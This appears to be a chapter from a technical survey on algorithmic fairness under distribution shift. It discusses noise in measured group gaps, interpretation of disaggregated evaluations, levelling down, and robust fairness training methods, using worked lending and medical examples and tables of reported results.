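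## What a measured gap does and does not show

A lender who runs a model with fairness training alongside one without it can compare their measured gaps. A larger gap in the fairness-trained model may be due to chance, and even a real difference doesn't show which model treats people less fairly.

### Noise in small groups

Suppose a lender accepts 35 of 50 applicants from a small group and 4,000 of 5,000 from a large one, a gap of 10 percentage points. The Wilson interval, which the software toolbox *meval* (2025) uses for rates such as accuracy and sensitivity, gives the range of true rates that fit an observed rate p among n people:

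(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

At 95% confidence (z = 1.96), the small group's true acceptance rate could be anywhere from 56% to 81%, so the true gap could be anywhere from about −1 to 24 points.

Sampling noise inflates the measured gap more when there are more groups, because the usual measure subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest. Five groups of 50 applicants with the same true rate of 70% would show an average gap of about 15 points. Testing both models on the same applicants removes some of this noise, since only the applicants on whom the models disagree affect the comparison.

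Noise can also affect the training itself, because most fairness methods penalize any gap in the source data, whether or not it is real. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls the result fairness overfitting. A correction for a gap that was only noise will not help on new records, even if they come from the same population, and a researcher could easily mistake the failure for an effect of distribution shift.

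The paper's remedy is to count only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. A gap with an interval of 3 to 17 points counts as 3, and the lender's gap counts as zero. A zero means the data can't show whether a gap exists. The smallest groups would score zero most of the time, even when a model treats them badly. Resampling the same few records doesn't solve this, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that intervals made that way are unreliable for extremely small samples.

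### Five failures that came from the measurement

Narla's September 2026 study of group-specific cut-offs covers 21 combinations of dataset and model. In 14 of them, the untreated demographic parity gap was above 0.2. The cut-offs narrowed the gap in nine of those 14 and widened it in five. In all five, the cut-offs narrowed the gap instead when Narla either left out groups with fewer than 30 test records or fitted the cut-offs on held-out records.

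| Data and model | Gap before and after, main results | Gap before and after, with the check | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.385 → 0.187 | Minimum group size |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.202 → 0.163 | Minimum group size |
| Census income, logistic regression | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.301 → 0.114 | Minimum group size |
| Census income, gradient boosting | 0.302 → 0.373 | 0.302 → 0.078 | Minimum group size |
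| Student grades, random forest | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.235 → 0.007 | Held-out records |

The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. The figure 0.714 is 5/7, so the gap probably depended only on the predictions for these eight people out of 1,235. A different prediction for one Asian defendant would have changed the gap by 14 percentage points.

The student model failed for another reason. It was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can memorize its training records, and it classified those records with 100% accuracy. Its scores were much more reliable for the students it was trained on than for new students, so cut-offs fitted to the training scores didn't suit the new students. The damage looks just like that of a distribution shift, even though the population hadn't changed.

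The earlier finding that the cut-offs widened three of the four gaps that started below 0.05 is weaker evidence than it seems. One of the three rose only from 0.018 to 0.019. The other two come from a single set of agricultural loans, where the groups are types of business. The reported checks don't cover any of the four gaps. It is still plausible that a method will mostly add noise when there is almost nothing to correct.

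Two of the eight evaluations use the same law school records, so they provide only seven independent sources. None of the evaluations includes a real shift. To test a monitoring system, Narla simulated a shift by moving each gap 60% of the way back to its untreated value, a method that cannot produce a reversal.

### Unequal results from a well-informed model

A real performance gap between groups can still be poor evidence of unfairness. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examine the common practice of measuring a model's performance separately for each group and treating any difference as a fault. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, they argue that when groups live in different circumstances, even the best possible model will usually perform unequally across them.

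Suppose that in both groups, applicants with strong files repay 90% of the time and applicants with middling files repay 60% of the time. The lender breaks even at an 80% repayment rate, so it accepts only applicants with strong files.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with strong files | 80% | 40% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 86% | 50% |

This lender knows every applicant's exact chance of repaying and treats equal files the same way, yet it has an equal opportunity gap of 36 points. To close the gap, it would have to make loans it expects to lose money on or refuse loans it expects to profit from.

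Pfohl and colleagues suggest a controlled comparison alongside the ordinary one. The evaluator reweights all the applicants until their mix of files matches group B's, then calculates

unexplained difference = group B's performance − everyone's performance, reweighted to group B's mix

In the example, both terms are 60% for correct decisions, so the mix of files explains the whole difference. Matching on inputs works here because the same file means the same thing in both groups. If the groups differ only in how common repayment is, the evaluator should match on outcomes instead, which works only if the model doesn't use group membership.

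In census data, differences in inputs explained much of the performance gaps between racial groups on the income task, but generally not on the public health insurance task. Fairness training backfired in four states on the insurance task, so the gaps there probably reflect more than differences in inputs.

A bad model can pass the controlled test. A lender that accepted the middling files and refused the strong ones would have an unexplained difference of zero, because its decisions depend only on the file. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct and that fairness means accurate prediction for every group.

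Their argument matters for distribution shift because the best achievable gap can change when a model is used in a new place. If 80% of both groups had strong files in the source city and the table describes the target city, the gap would grow from zero to 36 points without any new error by the lender. Comparing the model with an untreated one on the same target data accounts for this change, but doesn't establish that the model with the smaller gap is fairer.

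### Removing the unfair causes

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) proposes a different standard. A developer draws a diagram of how a patient's group, disease, image and recorded diagnosis influence one another. An expert then judges each causal pathway fair or unfair. The fairest model is the one that would perform best on data with the unfair pathways removed. Such data may not exist, but this definition makes fairness a distribution shift problem, with the biased records as the source and the hypothetical fair ones as the target.

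They give three medical examples, each of which may need a different remedy:

- Clinics in one area refer patients for ultrasound later than clinics elsewhere, so the disease looks more advanced in their scans.
- Unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one racial group.
- A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another.

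In the last case, an ordinary gap can make the worse model look better. Suppose 100 patients with reports in the second language are ill, but the extracted labels record only 75 of them as ill. A model that flags exactly those 75 has a perfect true positive rate on the recorded labels, though it misses a quarter of the ill patients. A model that finds all 100 appears to raise 25 false alarms.

Jones and Glocker created this kind of error by relabelling a quarter of one group's ill patients as healthy, then tested the models on correct labels. Accuracy for the mislabelled group did not fall significantly when a classifier had trouble identifying a patient's group from the image, because the model learned from the other group's correct labels. When the groups were easy to tell apart, as in chest X-rays, the model could learn the wrong labels for the mislabelled group alone.

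The approach's weak point is its causal diagram. Several diagrams can fit the same records, as in the tests that generated datasets from equivalent diagrams, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same model is fair. Deciding which pathways are unfair is also an ethical judgement. Jones and Glocker accept both points but argue that every fairness measure relies on such assumptions, usually unstated.

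### Who bears the mistakes

A gap with an innocent explanation still harms the people it disadvantages. In the lending example, half of group B's creditworthy applicants are refused, compared with one in seven of group A's. In medicine, a model that classifies an ill patient as healthy can leave that patient without treatment, as Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*.

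Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that biases in the datasets make such findings hard to interpret. The objection is strong if the labels are wrong, because some of the "missed" patients may not have been ill. But patients whose labels are right went undiagnosed, whatever the cause. Not all such gaps are noise, either. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, in the Boston X-rays, the rate of missed illness differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, with more than 25,000 images in each group.

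In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, the philosophers Lazar and Stone (2023) take a position between the two. They consider a model unjust if someone could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. On their view, a gap with an innocent statistical cause is less serious than one a developer could have avoided.

In the lending example, "best possible" means the best possible with the information in those files. If adding rent records made it possible to tell which of group B's middling applicants will repay, much of the gap would be avoidable. A missing feature can matter a lot, as English proficiency did for the income models moved to Puerto Rico. A large gap is a good reason to look for such a feature, though it doesn't prove unfair treatment.

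### Closing a gap by levelling down

A gap can also close because the better-served group does worse. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) connects this to an old objection to egalitarianism, that reducing inequality is no improvement if it only makes the better-off worse off. It suggests requiring equality but also setting a minimum for each group, based on how that group would fare with no fairness rule.

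*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found this problem in a deployed system. Under a legal settlement, Meta changed how it delivers ads for opportunities such as jobs. The change improved the settlement's fairness metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so the ads reached fewer people.

One of Narla's apparent successes is similar. An untreated model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Group-specific cut-offs brought the ratio to 0.97, but by raising the predicted default rate in every income group from under 4% to about 40%, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Some of this rise occurred because the cut-offs maximized balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for defaulters and repayers) and the untreated model did not.

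Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, work out when levelling down is unavoidable. They compare the best possible rule with and without a fairness constraint, so small samples and poor training can't explain the difference. The answer depends on whether the rule may use group membership.

If the fair rule may set a different cut-off for each group, it raises the cut-off for the advantaged group and lowers it for the disadvantaged one. The disadvantaged group's acceptance rate therefore never falls, and the advantaged group's never rises. But a smaller share of the disadvantaged group's accepted applicants will be qualified, which in lending means more defaults.

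Both groups can lose if the decision rule may not use group membership. US lenders are usually in this position because the law bars them from basing decisions explicitly on race or sex. In a hypothetical case, two groups of equal size apply for loans, and 60% of group A and 20% of group B have a qualification. The lender accepts everyone who has it and must then halve the gap in acceptance rates.

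| Rule | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 60% | 20% | 40 |
| Reject half of those with the qualification | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Also accept half of those without it | 80% | 60% | 20 |

Repayment rates determine whether it costs the lender less to reject qualified applicants or to accept more of the others. Suppose the lender breaks even when 50% of borrowers repay. If 55% of qualified applicants and 20% of the others repay, rejecting qualified applicants costs less, and both groups get fewer loans. If 90% and 45% repay, accepting more of the others costs less, and both groups get more loans. Yang, Chang and Chen call group B's qualified members "masked" candidates. Because they look like members of group A, a rule meant to help group B can lead the lender to refuse them a loan.

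Experiments on tabular records show less levelling down than the image studies do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, tested eight fairness methods on 44 tasks. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose substantially in 22% to 88% of tasks, while the advantaged group's fell substantially in 25% to 63%. The disadvantaged group's gains came mostly at the advantaged group's expense. When they applied the best method to the disadvantaged group alone, it kept its gains and the advantaged group lost nothing, while the overall acceptance rate rose by only about one percentage point.

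### Fairness without harm

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, built a benchmark, NH-Fair, around a stricter requirement. For every group a,

error of the treated model in group a ≤ error of the untreated model in group a

One study tuned 13 methods on seven image datasets and compared each with a carefully tuned untreated model. One method could not run on one dataset, which leaves 90 results.

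| Result on test images | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both groups better served | 29 |
| Worse-served group gains, the other loses | 9 |
| Both groups worse served | 39 |
| Worse-served group loses, the other gains | 13 |

The most common result was harm to both groups, but many of the losses were a fraction of a point, and the team had picked the untreated model as the best of many. Methods also fell into the same category on the validation and test images in only 49 of the 90 cases. Most of the datasets were not designed to include a shift, so much of this disagreement is probably noise.

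The exception is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is a misleading clue in training and much less of one in testing. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness there, but few improved both on pictures of people. Tan and colleagues warn that such datasets may make fairness problems look easier than they are.

RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images and is not designed to improve fairness, was the only method to rank in the top category on all seven datasets. But it usually helped the better-served group more, widening the accuracy gap on five of the seven, so the paper's claim that it consistently improves parity is too strong.

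With results like these, the verdict depends on the criterion. The GapReg method in the table penalizes gaps during training. The scores are accuracy in the first two rows and AUROC, on a scale of 0 to 100, in the third.

| Data and treatment | Gap | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Fairer by gap? | Fairer by worst group? | No harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces by sex, RandAugment | 0.87 → 1.44 | 66.34 → 67.69 | 67.21 → 69.13 | No | Yes | Yes |
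| Celebrities by sex, GapReg | 6.76 → 5.90 | 83.76 → 83.17 | 90.52 → 89.07 | Yes | No | No |
| Skin disease by skin tone, GapReg | 2.92 → 1.84 | 88.39 → 88.52 | 91.31 → 90.36 | Yes | Yes | No |

The same applies to reversals after a distribution shift. In the earlier cut-off example, the reversal left neither group with fewer loans, because the treated rule accepted as many of group A as the untreated rule did and more of group B. In the certificate example, the treated model accepted less than half as many of group B as the untreated model did, so the wider gap came with harm to the group the treatment was meant to help. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two gaps alone and also need each group's rates under both models.

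## Training for fairness and robustness together

Ordinary fairness training limits the gap on the source data but not how far each group's rate can move afterwards. A developer who expects a distribution shift can put the shift into the training problem:

minimize E[loss(f(X), Y)] subject to gap(f, Q) ≤ ε for every distribution Q in U

The average loss is over the source data. U is a set of distributions that contains the source data and every changed population the developer wants to prepare for. If U contains only the source data, this is ordinary fairness training.

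In the earlier cut-off example, the lender accepts group A from a score of 0.5, and group B's top score u was 0.8 in the source data. Suppose the lender expects u to end up anywhere from 0.8 to 1. With a cut-off of c for group B, the gap is |c/u − 0.5|, which is largest at one end of that range. The best cut-off makes the gaps at the two ends equal:

c/0.8 − 0.5 = 0.5 − c, so c = 0.444

| Rule | Cut-off for B | Gap at u = 0.8 (source) | Gap at u = 0.9 | Gap at u = 1 | Largest gap |
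|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.5 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Fairness-only | 0.4 | 0 | 5.6 | 10 | 10 |
| Robust | 0.444 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

The robust rule has a gap of 5.6 points on the source data, where the fairness-only rule has none, so an auditor who tests only on source data would prefer the fairness-only rule. If u never changes, the lender has given up parity without any benefit. A reversal is still possible, since the untreated rule has no gap at u = 1, but it now happens only when u is above 0.944 instead of 0.9, and the gap is at most 5.6 points.

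The lender cannot get the largest gap below 5.6 points by changing only group B's cut-off. To reach 5 points, it would have to lower group A's cut-off to 0.45 and set group B's at 0.4. Stricter limits on the gap lower both cut-offs further, until the lender accepts everyone. A rule that gives everyone the same answer has no gap in any population, so a small worst-case gap is useful only if the model is also accurate.

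A single number like u can't describe real shifts. The methods that follow differ mainly in what they use in place of U.

### Unlabelled records from the target

One of the earlier designs, from 2022, is fair consistency regularization. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* assumes that the developer has target records showing each person's inputs and group but not the outcome. Training repeats four steps:

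1. Train on the labelled source data with a fairness-only method such as LAFTR, the adversarial method from the census experiments.
2. Use the current model to label the source and target records, and keep only the labels it is confident about.
3. Alter each of those records, for example by cropping or rotating a photograph, and train the model to give the same answer as before.
4. Give more weight to groups with few confident labels, because the model is probably less consistent there.

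The alterations are meant to link the two populations. A frontal portrait from the source and a tilted one from the target may look alike after rotation, so the right label can spread from one to the other. If this works within each group, the equalized odds gap over both populations is at most

2/(c − 1) × (γ + μ + c × R)

Here c measures how well the alterations connect the members of a group, and must be above 3. The labelling model's error rates differ between groups by at most γ, the new model may disagree with its labels by at most μ, and R is the largest share of any group whose answer changes under some alteration. With c = 5, γ and μ at 5 points and R at 2 points, the bound is 10 points. But the theorem requires labels that are more than two thirds correct in every group, across both populations. A developer facing a severe shift may not have a model that accurate, and the practical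 version relies on repeated training to produce one.

An and colleagues first tested a model trained with LAFTR on computer-generated pictures of solid shapes, with colour as the protected attribute. The model stayed fair under what they call a subpopulation shift, where the source and target both had small and large objects but in different proportions. It became inaccurate and unfair under what they call a domain shift, where the source had only small objects and the target only large ones. Their theorem on when equality carries over covers only subpopulation shifts, because a model can behave unpredictably on object sizes absent from the source data.

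They then trained models on one collection of face photographs to tell men from women, and tested them on another. The protected attribute was race, and the gap was the average of the two differences in error rates.

| Training | Accuracy, target | Gap, source | Gap, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 74.5% | 4.8 | 9.9 |
| LAFTR | 74.4% | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| LAFTR with ordinary consistency training | 83.9% | 2.2 | 9.3 |
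| LAFTR with fair consistency training | 85.5% | 2.6 | 5.7 |

LAFTR halved the gap on the source data but lost the whole benefit on the target data. Ordinary consistency training, which skips step 4, made the model much more accurate but hardly any fairer. Combining a different fairness method with an adversary that makes the source and target images hard to tell apart gave an even smaller gap of 5.3 points, but accuracy was only 74.6%.

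Results depend heavily on the alterations. With only cropping and flipping, accuracy on the target fell from 85.5% to 77.3%, although the gap stayed small at 4.3 points. Good alterations are hard to find for census records, because adding random noise to a person's record doesn't reproduce the differences between people in California and Texas. An and colleagues acknowledge that this limited their results on tabular data.

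### Small changes to the model's weights

A method from 2023 needs no target records. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift*, start from an inequality that follows from the identity for splitting a target gap:

target gap ≤ source gap + |change in A's rate| + |change in B's rate|

Their method, robust fairness regularization (RFR), penalizes all three terms. A developer can measure the source gap but can't measure the two changes without target data. RFR replaces each of them with the largest rise in that group's average prediction that a small change to the model's weights could cause. To a first approximation, this rise is ρ, the size of the weight change, times the length of the gradient of that average with respect to the weights. With ρ = 0.01 and gradients of length 3 and 5, the two penalties add up to 0.08. CUMA, the curvature method from the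 census experiments, penalizes unequal sensitivity to changes in the inputs rather than the weights.

Jiang and colleagues justify the replacement with a theorem that, for any distribution shift, some change to the weights would have the same effect on the average loss. This equivalence is weak because a change that reproduces the average loss need not reproduce each group's acceptance rate. The theorem also doesn't establish how large ρ must be to cover a given shift, such as a move from Michigan to California.

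They tested the method on that shift and on a shift from 2016 to 2018, with sex as the protected attribute. The table gives accuracy and demographic parity gaps for predicting income.

| Training | Accuracy, 2016 to 2018 | Gap, 2016 to 2018 | Accuracy, Michigan to California | Gap, Michigan to California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 77.8% | 3.26 | 75.6% | 5.22 |
| Parity penalty | 77.7% | 2.09 | 75.5% | 2.88 |
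| Adversary | 75.9% | 2.41 | 73.4% | 1.04 |
| Fair consistency | 76.4% | 2.81 | 74.3% | 5.06 |
| RFR | 77.5% | 1.36 | 74.6% | 1.35 |

RFR did best when the data shifted over time. When the shift was to California, the model trained with an ordinary adversary had a smaller gap than RFR but was less accurate. Each method can trade accuracy for a smaller gap, so comparing methods by single rows of results is only a rough comparison. Fair consistency training barely improved on the untreated model in California, which is consistent with its dependence on good alterations.

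RFR's advantage also shrank as shifts became more severe. On versions of the Adult data with an artificial shift, its gap was 0.44 points under the mildest shift, compared with 0.83 for the adversary. Under the strongest shift, RFR had the larger gap, at 1.75 points compared with 1.28. Jiang and colleagues attribute this decline to the approximation, which holds only for small changes. Both methods still had much smaller gaps than the untreated model, which stayed at about 15 points throughout.

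### A ball around the measured unfairness

Also in 2023, Baharlouei and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Dr. FERMI*, applied distributionally robust optimization to the fairness measure itself. For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, the measure comes down to r², where r is the size of the correlation between decision and group. In one version of the method, U contains the populations in which that correlation is up to ε larger than in the source data. The worst value is then (r + ε)², so the developer can minimize

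loss + λ × (r + ε)²

with no need to search for the worst population. Another version works with very small batches of data, which matters for large datasets.

The formula is convenient, but it uses only the source correlation and doesn't account for which features the model relies on. In the earlier certificate example, with groups of equal size, r is 0.1 for job history and 0 for the certificate. Let the loss be the error rate and λ be 1. Without robustness (ε = 0), job history scores 0.30 + 0.01 = 0.31 and the certificate 0.32, so the developer gets the job-history model. With ε = 0.1, job history scores 0.34 and the certificate 0.33. Adding robustness therefore makes the developer switch to the certificate model, which has a gap of 30 points in the next city, compared with 10 for the job-history model.

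This example also contradicts the paper's main guarantee, which is that for any shift, some choice of λ and ε brings the demographic parity gap on the target below any chosen level. The proof compares the trained model with one that decides at random and counts the random model's penalty as zero, but by the paper's formula that penalty is λε². The certificate and the random model both have r = 0, and the certificate makes fewer errors, so training never chooses the random model, whatever λ and ε are. The gap in the next city therefore never falls below the 10 points of the job-history model. Baharlouei and Razaviyayn acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover accuracy and that a large ε can make a model inaccurate.

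The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. One experiment used models trained on Californian income records, with four groups by race and sex, and each method was set to an equal opportunity gap of 2 points on the training data. Across all 50 states, the four fairness-only methods had average gaps of 5.1 to 13.5 points. The best version of Dr. FERMI had an average gap of 3.5 points, and its accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 70.2% for the best fairness-only method. The experiment didn't include an untreated model, so we can't tell whether any of these gaps was a reversal.

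### Changes in group make-up

The newest of these methods, STABLE, protects against a single kind of shift. Taturyan and colleagues assume that the groups' shares of the population change but the people within each group don't, which leaves a fixed model's parity gap unchanged but not its overall rate of positive decisions. STABLE therefore aims to keep the overall rate Φ(π) close to a target t for every share π:

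average over π of (Φ(π) − t)² ≤ δ

The left side is the variance of Φ plus the squared distance between the average of Φ and t. The variance depends on the gap between the groups, so STABLE also limits that gap. Suppose a model accepts 44% of group A and 42% of group B, and the target is 50%. The gap is only 2 points, but the overall rate is 6 to 8 points below the target, whatever the mix of groups.

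To train the model, the developer:

1. draws 30 possible group shares and reweights the source records to match each one;
2. trains a simple model on each reweighted version;
3. adds two models that give everyone the same answer and, in most settings, 20 models trained on partly flipped labels, to provide a wider choice of gaps;
4. finds the mixture of all these models that minimizes a bound on the loss while satisfying the limit.

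The target t is normally the untreated model's average prediction on the training data. In the experiment described at the start of the discussion of fairness training, Taturyan and colleagues also tested STABLE on the eleven states outside California. They compared it with a variant with an objective like SA-DRO's, which is designed to counter the majority's influence, and with Shifty, a 2022 algorithm that returns a model only if the model passes a statistical test of fairness under possible changes in group make-up. The table gives the average gap over the eleven states, and its last column gives the distance from the target in the worst state.

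| Method | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Distance from target rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 75.1% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Constraint during training | 76.0% | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Adjusted outputs | 75.3% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| SA-DRO variant | 75.8% | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 | 40.3 |

Both fairness-only methods narrowed the gap but left the overall rate further from its target than it was with no treatment. STABLE kept the rate closest to its target, but its gap was no smaller than its variant's. Adjusting the outputs gave a smaller average gap than STABLE did, though that result varied a lot between runs. When the aim was equal opportunity, STABLE and its variant both had an average gap of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for the better of the two fairness-only methods.

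Shifty's tiny gap has little value, because Shifty is about as accurate as a model that predicts everyone earns $50,000 or less. Nationally, that is true of about 63% of people in this task. On Adult and COMPAS, Shifty returned no model in up to half of the runs at some settings. When that happens, a developer at least learns that the data can't support the guarantee.

On Adult, STABLE lost more accuracy than other methods when the parity limit was tight. Its fairness gap stayed fairly small in the real states, but the theory doesn't explain why, because those states differ in more than their group shares. Taturyan and colleagues also chose its settings using data from three further states, which gave it some information about populations outside California.

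### Whether robustness alone would do

Without fairness training, a model that is robust to distribution shift can still be unfair. The gap between two groups' rates after a shift equals the original gap plus the difference between the changes in the two rates. Robustness can at best limit those changes, so it leaves the original gap in place.

Rivas and Frank (2026) show this in an experiment on the Adult data in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. They used adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail. In the strongest test, the attack could change each of six numerical fields, such as age and weekly hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They then added a limit, which they call a budget, on the demographic parity gap. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on low earners.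 Each gap is the rate for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity gap, clean | Parity gap, attacked | Equal opportunity gap, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, untreated | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 | 12.2 |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 | 17.3 |
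| Logistic regression, adversarial with budget | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 | −3.0 |
| Neural network, untreated | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 | 8.0 |
| Neural network, adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| Neural network, adversarial with budget | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 | −8.7 |

Adversarial training prevented most of the growth in the parity gap under attack, but it hardly changed the gap on clean data, which stayed at about 18 points. Adding the budget roughly halved the gap, and both models remained more accurate under attack than the untreated ones.

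In *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, Mehta (2025) treats unfairness, reliance on misleading clues and unbalanced groups as one problem, measured by how much a model's prediction reveals about a person's group once the true outcome is known. Mehta argues that if two problems have nearly the same value on this measure and their inputs overlap enough, accuracy in the worst group will be nearly the same, and a remedy for one should work for the other. For example, a clue present in 95% of one class and 5% of the other should do as much damage as an imbalance of 19 to 1.

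Mehta reports agreement in all six pairs of datasets tested, but three of the six observed differences in worst-group accuracy exceed the paper's stated 3-point standard for agreement. For celebrity photographs and the Adult census records, the predicted difference was 4.1 points and the observed difference was 3.7. But in the paper's own results, untreated models have worst-group accuracies of 47.2% and 71.2% on these datasets, a difference of 24 points. For the photographs and a set of online comments, the reported difference is 5.1 points, but the results show a difference of at least 10 points for every training method.

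The theorem has problems too. Suppose a model is right for 90% of every group in one population and 70% of every group in another, with equal error rates for both outcomes. Once the outcome is known, its predictions give no information about group, so the measure is zero in both populations, but worst-group accuracy differs by 20 points. The theorem also assumes that the two problems use the same kind of input, but photographs and census records are different kinds. Training to improve results for the worst group can help with both misleading clues and unfairness, but this paper doesn't establish that the problems are equivalent.

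### Where the aims conflict

Adversarial training can make a model less fair. Rivas and Frank cite earlier work in which it widened accuracy differences between classes and increased a measure of unfairness on the Adult dataset. In their own experiment, it raised the equal opportunity gap of logistic regression on clean data from 12.2 to 17.3 points. The size of that increase is uncertain because there were only three runs, with a standard deviation of over 4 points.

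Fairness training could make a group easier to attack if it moves the group's cut-off into a range where many people score, because small changes would then flip many decisions. To detect this, the developer would need to count how many people in each group score close to the cut-off.

A strict fairness limit can also cancel the accuracy gained from robust training. With the strictest limit, logistic regression had a parity gap of only 0.25 points under the strongest attack, but its balanced accuracy was 59.0%, lower than the untreated model's 64.1%. The neural network was still more accurate than its untreated version, at 67.0% against 62.8%.

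The budget also changed who benefited under a different criterion. Before it, the models found a larger share of the high earners among men. Afterwards, they found a larger share among women. Rivas and Frank call this an equal-opportunity reversal, which means a change of direction and not necessarily a larger gap. For logistic regression the gap became much smaller. For the neural network under the strongest attack, it went from 6.4 points in favour of men with no treatment to 9.8 in favour of women, so by size it was less fair than the untreated model. (The standard deviations there are about 5 points, so even that is tentative.)

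The direction changes because a larger share of men than of women in these records are high earners, so even a model with equal error rates for both sexes has a parity gap. To narrow that gap, the developer has to treat women more favourably than men with the same outcome. Some of this can come from a difference in false positive rates, but a tight enough limit on the gap will usually push the true positive rates apart as well. The conflict is between two fairness criteria. The experiment doesn't show that robust training makes it worse, because it includes no model with a budget but without adversarial training.

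A model can be more robust for some groups than for others. In *FairSAM*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) study image models trained on clean pictures and then used on pictures with noise, snow, fog or motion blur. They measure the difference between the groups' drops in accuracy. Their method builds on sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model to keep its training loss low even after the worst small change to its parameters. The standard version lets the largest group dominate, so FairSAM gives each group the same total weight. If 900 training pictures show older people and 100 show younger people, each picture of a younger person starts with nine times the weight of each picture of an older person. On two collections of face images, Dai and colleagues report better accuracy and more equal drops in accuracy than with the other methods they tested.

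Two groups can lose the same amount of accuracy and still have unequal accuracy, though. If accuracy falls from 95% to 85% in one group and from 75% to 65% in the other, the measured disparity is zero, but the second group is still 20 points worse off. If it falls from 90% to 85% in one group and stays at 80% in the other, the measured disparity is 5 points, although the gap between the groups has halved. The measure covers only the effect of the corruption, so a developer also has to check the accuracy gap on clean pictures.

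### Choosing which shifts to prepare for

All these methods depend on a guess about what will change. The cut-off example shows the effect of a bad guess. In each row, the lender chooses group B's cut-off to minimize the largest gap over the stated range.

| Range of u the lender prepares for | Cut-off for B | Gap if u stays at 0.8 | Gap if u rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only (fairness-only) | 0.400 | 0 | 10 |
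| 0.8 to 0.85 | 0.412 | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.444 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.375 | 3.1 | 12.5 |

The range from 0.8 to 0.85 is too narrow and leaves the lender nearly as exposed to a large rise in u as it would be with no protection. The range from 0.6 to 1 is too wide if group B was never likely to fall behind. The lender lowers the cut-off in case group B does fall behind, so when u rises to 1 the gap is larger than under the fairness-only rule, even though the range included u = 1.

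Methods that allow any change within a fixed distance of the source data can guarantee almost nothing if that distance is large. Taturyan and colleagues calculate that, when the groups are equal in size in the source data, covering every group share from 10% to 90% requires a distance of 0.37, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That distance also covers the population left after removing any 30% of the applicants. In the cut-off example with groups of equal size, the fairness-only rule accepts people in group B who make up 25% of all applicants. If they were removed, the rule would accept half of group A and nobody in group B. Training against such cases pushes a model towards giving everyone the same answer.

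A narrow set of shifts avoids this problem, but it can leave out the shift that occurs. A lender who prepares only for changes in the groups' shares would keep the cut-off at 0.4, because such changes never create a parity gap at that cut-off. If group B's scores then rise, the lender has the full 10-point gap. Similarly, training a hospital's model on blurred pictures doesn't prepare it for sicker patients.

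A developer often can't tell from source data alone which kind of shift to expect, as in the certificate example. Records from several places can help, because the developer can hold some of them out and check whether the chosen set covers the differences between places. Unlabelled records from the new place help more. Demographic parity, unlike equal opportunity, doesn't depend on who repays, so a lender can compare the treated and untreated models' gaps on the next city's applications before making any loans there. In the certificate example, the lender would see that the treated model has the larger gap.
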